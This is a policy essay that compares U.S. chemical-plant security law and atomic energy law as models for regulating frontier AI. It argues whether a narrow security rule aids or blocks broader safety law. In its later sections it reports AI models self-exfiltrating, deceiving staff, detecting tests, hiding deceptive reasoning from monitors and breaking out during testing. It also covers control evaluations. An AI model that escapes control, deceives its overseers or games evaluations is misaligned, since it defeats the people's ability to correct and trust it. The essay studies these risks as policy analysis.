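The committee was right that the program was struggling. By late 2014, seven years after the rules took effect, the department had approved security plans for about 900 plants, roughly a quarter of those it considered high-risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* also describes an error in one of the tools the department used to assign tiers. Officials noticed it in 2010, believed they had fixed it, and found it again in 2011. After they reviewed about 500 plants, the number in the highest tier fell from 219 to 102. The department was in a poor position to ask for broader authority while it was still working out which plants it regulated.

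### Secret without being classified

The Department of Homeland Security created a category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information for the plants' assessments, security plans and related records. The public could not get these records under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state laws. The records were not classified, but Congress ordered courts and officials to treat them "as if the information were classified material" when the department took enforcement action against a plant. The department called this a "novel mandate".

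Some of this secrecy was sensible, since a list of a plant's security weaknesses would help a terrorist. But the department also decided in 2007 not to create a system for notifying people that a regulated plant was nearby. Residents could still learn about chemical stocks through older right-to-know laws, which section 550 left in place, but not whether the plant had failed a security inspection. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security could sue to make an owner comply.

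One commenter worried that workers injured by toxic substances would be unable to prove in court what had harmed them. The department replied that naming a chemical would not necessarily reveal protected information, and that the Secretary could release records if it did reveal such information. Other commenters wanted protection for employees who reported security failures. The department said section 550 gave it no power to protect them and promised a telephone line for anonymous tips. Congress added protection against retaliation in the 2014 act, one of the few ways the program grew.

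### Seventeen years of temporary authority

The original authority was due to end in October 2009. Congress extended it through a series of spending measures until the 2014 act gave the program four more years. A 2019 law extended it to April 2020, and later extensions took it to July 2023. Congress could have widened the rules at each deadline, but it mostly just extended the program. In December 2019 a House committee approved a bill that would have required an independent study of the exemptions and given employees more say in security plans, but Congress passed a plain extension instead.

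In July 2023, almost 17 years after the chemical security program began, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee defended it as an acceptable start and argued for another extension. In a floor statement reproduced by Vote Smart, the member called the program "not perfect" and said that two more years would give committees time to consider improvements, including ones for worker safety, first responders and communities exposed to pollution.

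The House passed the extension 409 to 1. On July 26, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky argued against the program in the Senate, saying that compliance costs kept new companies out of the industry and that the program duplicated other agencies' work. A motion to take up the House bill failed that day. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports that a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did find overlap with six other federal programs. The review also found gaps where the exemptions applied, which is an argument for a wider program.

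The authority expired the next day, a Thursday. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023), from the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, reports that senators worked late that day to pass the defense authorization act for 2024 by 86 votes to 11 and then left until September. Congress had created the chemical program through a must-pass bill, but the Senate passed this one without extending the program.

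By then the industry was defending the program. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that company officials joined lawmakers in warning of security risks. The American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update* says the trade group also told congressional leaders that without the program, agencies with no expertise in terrorism might step in, or states and cities might write a patchwork of their own rules. Companies that had resisted a broad duty now valued this narrower one, partly because it kept other regulators away.

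### After the lapse

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the program in its last years and stopped all inspections and enforcement when the program lapsed. Four months later, Kelly Murray, then CISA's associate director for chemical security, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals. Murray could only estimate because plants no longer had to report. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* notes that more than a third of inspections had found a security gap.

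Congress has still not revived the program. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the owners of about 3,200 high-risk plants now decide how much security they need. CISA expanded a voluntary program of advice and site visits, then cut most of the visits after its chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025.

Companies told GAO that they most missed the program's background checks, because only the government can compare employees' names with the terrorist watchlist. The program had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000, and being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and even one infiltrator could do great damage. GAO recommended offering plants the checks on a voluntary basis. The Department of Homeland Security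 refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

It is hard to say how much danger the lapse has created. GAO's report describes no terrorist attack on a plant since 2023, but such attacks are so rare that three years without one is weak evidence. CISA has not assessed the lapse's effects, and it no longer keeps the old inspection records in a form that GAO could review. As a result, the government can't readily use the program's data, which it protected from the public for 16 years, to find out whether the program worked.

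### Atomic energy: monopoly and secrecy

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, made the government the owner of all fissionable material, and in practice kept private companies from running reactors. In this case a security scare did narrow the bill while Congress was writing it. Senator Brien McMahon's original version had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final act had a section on "control" of information instead.

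The act defined "restricted data" as information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, unless the commission chose to release it. Restricted data was secret as soon as anyone produced it, even if no official had classified it. The commission could also set health standards, but it was mostly supervising its own laboratories and contractors, in secret.

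The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed, documented some of the consequences in its 1995 report. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. In April 1947 a commission official wrote that documents on human experiments should be secret if they might "have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The committee also found that officials screened papers on contamination and worker hazards for their effect on insurance claims. These concerns had little to do with Soviet spies, but officials could keep any atomic document secret, so they did not need a good security reason each time.

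### The 1954 act and the 1974 split

By the early 1950s, companies wanted to build nuclear power plants, and President Eisenhower wanted the United States to lead the world in peaceful uses of the atom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under license. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission to refuse any license that would endanger the national defense or "the health and safety of the public". Anyone whose interests a license affected could ask for a hearing. Previously, the commission could choose whether to regulate safety. The act made safety a condition that every private reactor had to meet.

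The commission opened up gradually. In 1956 its safety advisers concluded that there was too little evidence to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report. Labor unions challenged the permit and eventually lost in the Supreme Court, but in 1957 Congress required the commission to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish its advisers' reports on them. Licensing made this possible because it gave outsiders a specific application to contest and Congress a specific document to demand. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, without a serious release of radiation to its surroundings.

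The 1954 act also created a deeper problem by making the commission promote the industry it licensed. By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside the commission were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, development and weapons production.

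Atomic energy rules took 28 years to widen, from the first act to an independent regulator, and the wider rules applied mainly to civilian power. Nuclear weapons plants stayed mostly outside the new commission's authority, so people living near them gained much less from the reforms than people living near power stations. Restricted data also remains a legal category.

### Why only one of them widened

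| Condition | Atomic energy | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|
| What companies needed from Congress | Permission to own reactors | Nothing, since they were already in business |
| Industry's position | Wanted a new law in 1954 | Fought mandatory safer technology, then defended the narrow program |
| Regulator | A permanent commission, then an independent one | An office with temporary authority |
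| Expiry date | None | Three years at first, then repeated extensions |
| Accidents | The worst came after the main reforms | A 2013 explosion changed the law very little |
| Other federal safety law | Little that applied to reactors | EPA and OSHA programs |

Commercial demand is probably the main reason the atomic energy rules expanded to cover safety and the chemical plant rules did not. In 1954 power companies could not enter the nuclear business unless Congress changed the law, so Congress could attach a safety duty to something they badly wanted. Chemical companies already had their plants, and every proposal to widen the security rules meant new costs with nothing in return. Unlike a fence, safer technology would also have changed how they made their products.

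Accidents explain less than one might expect. The 1954 safety duty came before any serious accident at an American commercial reactor, and Three Mile Island, the worst such accident, happened in 1979, five years after the split. The chemical program did have a disaster to learn from in April 2013, when a fertilizer store exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The owner had never reported to the Department of Homeland Security, though the site appears to have held enough of the listed chemicals to require it, and the department had not noticed. A federal working group then asked Congress for permanent authority, faster enforcement and an end to the water exemption. Congress authorized the program for four years and kept the exemption.

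The expiry dates did some harm, but less than the lapse suggests. In the Congressional Research Service's account, a deadline makes a later Congress decide whether a program deserves to continue, but it also leaves companies and officials uncertain. Supporters of a wider program had to bargain while the existing one was about to expire, which favored anyone content with a plain extension. But making the program permanent would not by itself have produced a majority for safer technology.

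The EPA's experience also suggests that industry resistance mattered more than the security framing. Its accident-prevention program is a safety rule, and it got further than security law in promoting safer technology but faced much the same opposition. After the West explosion, the agency used the program to pursue safer technology, and a January 2017 rule required some refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to evaluate safer alternatives. The first Trump administration withdrew that requirement in 2019, the Biden administration restored a version of it in 2024, and in 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule again.

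### How far the analogy with AI goes

The analogy between AI and atomic energy is popular. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most capable AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Both works are about agreements between countries, so applying the history of American licensing law to AI extends the analogy beyond what they cover. Writers on AI seldom mention the chemical standards.

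Frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry than atomic energy on the condition that seems to have mattered most. Developers already build and sell their models without a license, so Congress can't offer them market access in exchange for a duty to test for misalignment. It could offer them relief from state laws, which chemical companies also wanted, and the FRONTIER Act proposes such a trade. AI security rules are also easy to end, as the chemical program was. A president can revoke the June order, and Congress has not established CAISI in law.

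The atomic analogy fails on ownership and materials. In 1946 the government owned the technology and decided how much of it to release, whereas private companies built today's models. Officials could also count and guard uranium, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another. The pace also differs, since Congress took eight years to add the safety duty and developers now release new frontier models several times a year.

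The chemical analogy fails because the two fields differ in what other laws cover. When Congress excluded accidents from section 550, the EPA and OSHA were already regulating them, so a narrow security rule left a smaller gap. No federal agency has a comparable duty to prevent accidents with frontier models. If an AI security rule leaves out models that go wrong on their own, the only other binding rules are a few state laws.

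## Is a narrow security rule a cost or an acceptable start?

Supporters of a security rule that covers only the theft of model weights or models' hacking ability think it would do some good immediately and give Congress something to build on. Opponents expect it to take the place of a better law. The two sides disagree about what Congress would do next, even if they agree completely about what the rule leaves out.

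### What Congress will pass

One argument for starting with a narrow security rule is that it may be easier to pass. The 2026 defense act became law with its AI provisions, while stand-alone AI bills were still waiting for a House vote in mid-September 2026. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the security framing "may attract enough support from defense-minded lawmakers" to make strict rules possible in a Congress wary of regulation. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, published the article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine.

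Arnold thinks the leading AI laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies and wants the government to sort models into tiers by risk. Developers of low-risk models would have to disclose a little but would otherwise be unrestricted. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about them and run safety evaluations, while the government enforced secrecy around the weights and the most sensitive methods. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centers, require security clearances for staff, and treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets under a new classification system.

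Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a lighter law that would make companies disclose their safety evaluations and plans. Arnold replies that disclosure suits a drug company, where the main worry is the product, but does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. Arnold cites a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. The government would share the cost of better defenses, so companies might not see them as a regulatory burden.

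Arnold's plan is less narrow than most security rules. One of its proposed tests for a high-risk model is "goal preservation under adversarial conditions", or roughly whether the model keeps its goals when someone tries to change them. This is close to what misalignment researchers look for. But high-risk developers' duties mostly concern guards, clearances and secrecy, and a company could fulfil them all while its model deceived the company's staff. Secrecy over methods would also make such deception harder for outsiders to find. METR and Redwood Research could publish their analysis of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI was free to show them the transcripts.

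The argument from votes is also weaker than it looks. California, New York and Illinois all passed public-safety laws on frontier models, so the obstacle is Congress rather than the idea of such a law. Some of what Congress did pass required very little. Arnold supported a bill directing the NSA to write a security "playbook" for AI. Four months later, section 6601 of the defense act gave the NSA a similar job but left companies free to ignore the result.

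### Stolen weights escape every other rule

Nearly all AI safety rules work by constraining the developer. An auditor examines the company, and a regulator can order it to withdraw a model. A thief who has copied the weights is subject to neither and can also remove the model's safeguards. On this view, protecting weights comes first because the other rules depend on it.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that the models most worth stealing are those companies use internally for months before release. It argues that competition is unlikely to protect them, because a company that slows down to improve its security may lose to a careless rival. The research organization RAND ranks AI developers' defenses in five levels, from stopping hobbyists to withstanding the most capable states. Google's documentation for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 mentioned only the second level.

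Strong security would hinder a misaligned model as well as a spy. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, singles out the danger of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there. Its operators would then lose most of their power to change it or shut it down.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, has the best reply to the theft argument. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. In later British and American tests of hacking ability, some Chinese models were also only months behind. If a rival can build or download something nearly as good within months, securing the weights protects only a short lead.

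A short lead can still be useful. AI Frontiers calls the time between a capability's appearance inside a company and its public release an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can find and fix flaws in their software. Theft of a model's weights would end that period early. This is a good reason to protect weights soon, but not a reason to leave misalignment out of the same law.

### Can security testers take on misalignment?

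A government that tests models for hacking ability needs secure computers, cleared staff and agreements with developers. It could use all of these to test for misalignment too, which would make the narrow rule a first step toward a wider one. In August 2025, AI Frontiers proposed that CAISI extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development, before a model is ready for release. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test.

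CNAS makes the fullest case that security agencies should want to do this. Until recently, AI systems were not capable enough for most sensitive military work. CNAS expects that as they improve, a lack of trust will limit their use instead, because an army can't give a model access to its networks if it doesn't know what the model will do there. Making a system more capable usually reduces ordinary errors, but it may not correct misalignment. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, a more capable version may only hit them more often.

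The paper also explains why security testers already have some of the tools for dealing with misalignment. A model sabotaged by an enemy and one that acquired bad aims in training can behave in much the same way, so many methods for detecting and containing one also work on the other. Like Apollo Research, CNAS wants agencies to run control evaluations, in which a team gets the access a misaligned model would have, such as the ability to send emails or read code, and looks for ways to do harm without being caught. CNAS also recommends adding alignment to CAISI's areas of work and hiring people who understand it.

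But the old tests would need changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time in some misalignment evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. CNAS therefore proposes realistic imitations of military networks, like the "cyber ranges" where security teams practice. It also warns that crude testing can make deception harder to detect. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If the government rejects every model that reveals such an intention, developers have an incentive to train models to stop writing it down, and the models may still deceive.

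A more basic difficulty is whose intentions the model should follow. CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing attempts" among the ways misalignment could appear in national-security work. An intelligence agency has good reason to worry about a model that leaks secrets because it has misunderstood a lawful operation. If the operation were unlawful, many citizens would welcome the leak, but the agency would still record it as a fault. CNAS acknowledges that security work sometimes requires secrecy and deception, which developers usually train models to avoid. The Pentagon could therefore design excellent tests for its own models that still don't check what the public would want checked.

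CNAS shows that misalignment can be a security problem, and Britain's AI Security Institute already treats it as one. Very little of this argument applies to societal harms. A general has to care whether a model follows orders, but has no professional reason to ask how it is used to assess job applicants.

### Rivalry as an argument against rules

Abiri mainly argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri counters that the lead disappears too quickly to justify lasting risks, that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models give enemies better tools for propaganda and biological weapons.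 Abiri concludes that national security calls for stronger rules.

How companies have used the language of rivalry is important for deciding whether to start with a narrow rule. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI said that state AI laws could "undermine" national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models with a national framework it described as focused on protecting national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the same argument back to campaigns against a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms.

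A senator who wins a narrow rule by talking about China may strengthen the argument opponents will use against the next rule. A ban on DeepSeek and a duty to test American models for deception both concern security, but only the testing duty could slow an American company.

One weakness of the objection is that companies will use the argument about China whatever the senator does. They used it against SB 1047, a safety bill. Abiri also wants to reclaim the language of security rather than abandon it, and spends much of the article trying to show that a patriot should favor regulation. If that can succeed, a supporter of broader rules might do better to argue about what security requires than to avoid the word.

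### Lower standards and false reassurance

Khlaaf and West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, make a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that talk of an arms race has weakened the standards for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough for military use.

They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear power. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act. Starr thought engineers should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should choose the threshold. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, or about 100 deaths per million people a year.

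Engineers in other dangerous industries still work with numbers like these. The strictest of four standard levels allows a safety system to fail at most 0.01 percent of the times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to 10 percent. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies instead promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or stating an acceptable probability. On a rough comparison, even the American models in CAISI's DeepSeek tests, with their 8 percent failure rate against jailbreaks, would meet only the loosest level.

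Khlaaf and West also object to general tests of capability. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence that it can safely help choose targets. They fear that officials, reassured by borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

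That fear applies to narrow laws as well. A hospital that hears the government has reviewed a model may assume the review covered dangerous medical errors, when it measured only the model's ability to hack. The hospital may then use the model carelessly. Members of Congress could similarly conclude that they had dealt with AI, which would remove the pressure for a better law.

Parts of this argument have good answers. Khlaaf and West write about AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, so their evidence doesn't directly concern laws on developers. The history they recount also shows that rivalry need not lower standards, because Starr and others set strict limits for nuclear power during the Cold War. A broader law might not satisfy them either, since they regard most work on alignment as speculative and ill-defined. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the attack on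 Hugging Face. Their demand for numbers has held up better, because even the FRONTIER Act sets no fixed limit on catastrophic risk.

### Who sets the agenda

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how security agencies might gain control of the subject without a law granting it. Each crisis gives officials a reason to ask for more information and more influence over releases. According to the essay, they will probably begin with reports and evaluations, move on to conditions on who may use a model, and end with secret development work and government priority over computing power. The companies would stay in private hands but behave more like defense contractors. By the essay's account, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised a decision among themselves in the dispute over Fable 5.

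A narrow law could speed this up by giving one agency the staff, budget and contacts. Later questions about AI would tend to go to that agency, which would see them in terms of its own work. The law could also reduce outside scrutiny. Khlaaf and West observe that company secrecy already hides how developers build their models and that classification hides how the military uses them, so a model that passes from a developer to the military may never face an independent examiner. The secrecy around the June order's model review suggests that models for the general public can also escape independent examination.

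The agencies are less single-minded than this suggests. The NSA helped write a public definition of an AI incident that deliberately leaves out foreign attackers. CNAS wants security agencies to fund independent evaluators because developers have conflicts of interest and no single organization will catch every fault. It also suggests that agencies doing sensitive work consider buying from at least two developers, so that one misaligned model can't affect all of that work at once.

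Security framing can also weaken support for safety rules abroad, an effect that is easier to overlook. The Cairo Review essay argues that if Washington presents safety rules and the containment of China as one policy, Beijing will read every safety standard as an attempt to shut it out. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Still, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Axios, so rivalry has not ruled out talks.

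### Does the security label win support?

The argument for starting with a narrow rule depends on the word "security" winning votes. We found no experiment comparing voters' or legislators' support for the same AI rule when it is presented as security law and when it is presented as safety law. The closest studies suggest that the label wins less support than the people who use it believe.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran a field experiment on state legislators. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Each version contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China,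 and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that, compared with background emails, expert information raised state legislators' engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Whether the emails emphasized competition or ethics made no difference. This was true regardless of party. The study measured clicks rather than votes, and members of Congress might respond differently because, unlike state legislators, they oversee the armed forces. The study also came before ChatGPT, when few legislators had much at stake in AI.

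In an older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) told all its American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, others read one of two similar warnings about catastrophic war, quoting either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no article. The article about staying ahead changed opinions very little. The Musk warning reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27 percent, while the Hawking warning had little effect. Since even the control group had heard about the arms race, the experiment can't show what people would think if nobody mentioned it. It also asked about military investment and cooperation with China, not about rules for developers.

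*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, randomly varying several features of a policy to find out which ones people prefer. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or the military. The result gives no sign that people want safety only for military AI, though telling people that a rule is about military AI is not quite the same as justifying it on security grounds.

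Ordinary polls point the same way, with some complications. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, and mandatory "safety and security standards" beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such rules, and because the option combined safety with security, we can't tell which of them people liked. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were less keen on regulation. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. People can hold both opinions, and a poll can show which matters more to them only if it makes them choose.

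Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages about AI. The groups were not a randomized experiment, but one message worked with all four. It began with everyday problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. Washington has taken up these issues in nearly the reverse order.

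The evidence from Washington itself is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. Sacks told Transformer that the open secret is to "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes most AI regulation, has said that officials who favor regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Both may be right, since mentioning China seems to help proposals that spend money or restrict Chinese products and to hurt those that impose obligations on American companies. If so, the security label makes a narrow rule easier to pass and a broad one harder.

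### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a narrow law is worth 20 and a broad law, which would include everything in the narrow one, is worth 100. The chance of a broad law later is 30 percent if Congress passes nothing now, and b if it passes the narrow law now.

Waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Starting narrow is worth 100 if the broad law follows and 20 if it doesn't:

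20(1 − b) + 100b = 20 + 80b

This is more than 30 when b is above 12.5 percent. The narrow law could therefore cut the chance of a broad law by more than half, from 30 percent to 13 percent, and still be the better choice. To make their case, opponents have to show that a narrow law makes a broad one much less likely, not just less likely.

Most of the arguments above are about b. Reusable testing capacity and the CNAS case for treating misalignment as a security problem would raise it. False reassurance, an agency that guards its territory, and companies that accept the narrow law to avoid a wider one would lower it. Atomic energy law widened and chemical security law hardly did, but two cases are too few to estimate a probability.

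The other numbers matter too, and people could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Change to the example | Starting narrow is better if b is above |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Chance of a broad law after waiting is 60%, not 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a broad law after waiting is 10% | 0%: starting narrow is always better |
| Narrow law is worth 40, not 20 | 0%: starting narrow is always better |
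| Narrow law does some harm and is worth only 5 | 26% |
| Narrow law does more harm than good and is worth −10 | 36% |

Someone who thinks, as Arnold seems to, that theft is among the greatest dangers would give the narrow law a high value and could stop worrying about b. Someone who expects the new Congress to act on its members' hostility to AI would put the chance of a broad law after waiting well above 30 percent, and would need a much better reason to accept the narrow one. The last row covers a rule that hides test results, misleads the public and protects little, which is worth passing only if it makes a broad law more likely.

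The simple version also leaves out time. Suppose the values build up evenly over ten years, so that the broad law is worth 10 a year and the narrow law 2. If Congress waits and then has a 30 percent chance of passing a broad law after two years, waiting is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. Starting narrow is worth 20 over the ten years, plus 8 for every year the broad law is in force. If the broad law would also come after two years, starting narrow is better as long as b is above about 6 percent. If it would come after eight years, which is how long Congress took to add a safety duty to atomic energy law, b has to be above 25 percent. A narrow law that delays the broad one can therefore do as much damage as one that makes it less likely.

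### Four features that would change the odds

Congress can influence b when it drafts the narrow law. The most important choice may be whether to leave state laws in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing state laws are worth 15. If the narrow law leaves them in place, the two together are worth 35, and starting narrow is better when b is above about 8 percent. If it overrides them, b has to be above about 26 percent.

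An override of state laws would also weaken the pressure for a broad law. If Congress gives companies relief from state laws in return for a rule on weight security, it has less to bargain with later. Sponsors may answer that the narrow law can't pass without the override. If so, they could limit the override to matters the narrow law regulates, so that a federal duty to guard weights would not displace California's duty to address loss of control. They could also have the override expire after a few years.

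A review date would make Congress return to the subject, but the rule should not expire on that date. The chemical program's expiry dates led Congress to extend it repeatedly without changing it, and then to let it lapse. Congress could make the AI rule permanent and require an independent body to report within two years on any serious AI incidents the rule did not cover. Congress could easily ignore a report, so the law could also require a hearing and a committee vote on the recommendations. This would not guarantee a wider law, but members who rejected one would have to do so in public.

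Unclassified summaries, like the public part of the defense act's report on advanced AI, would address false reassurance. A summary of model tests should name the hazards that examiners tested for and the ones they did not. For example, it could say that a model passed a test of hacking ability but that nobody tested it for deception. This would give an attacker nothing useful, but it would stop the developer from advertising a general government approval and give critics a specific gap to complain about. The statute should require agencies to list the untested hazards, because they would probably leave them out if they could.

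The fourth feature is a definition of the hazard that officials can extend. AI Frontiers comes close by calling for standards that grow stricter as models become more capable, but stricter standards don't necessarily cover new kinds of danger. A statute could begin with theft and cyberattacks and let the agency add other hazards after public notice and comment. The definition of a "control incident" that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October would be a good first addition. Congress should say explicitly that the agency may add uninstructed behavior by a model, since a court might otherwise find that a law about theft gives the agency no such power.

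Companies would lobby against a law with an open-ended definition because they couldn't predict its reach, and an administration could use the definition to add political tests, for instance by calling unwelcome opinions a security hazard. Requiring that any new hazard be capable of causing serious physical or financial harm would limit these dangers, but it would also exclude much discrimination and surveillance. A narrow security law can plausibly be expanded to cover misalignment, but for most societal harms it matters more that the law leaves the states free to act.
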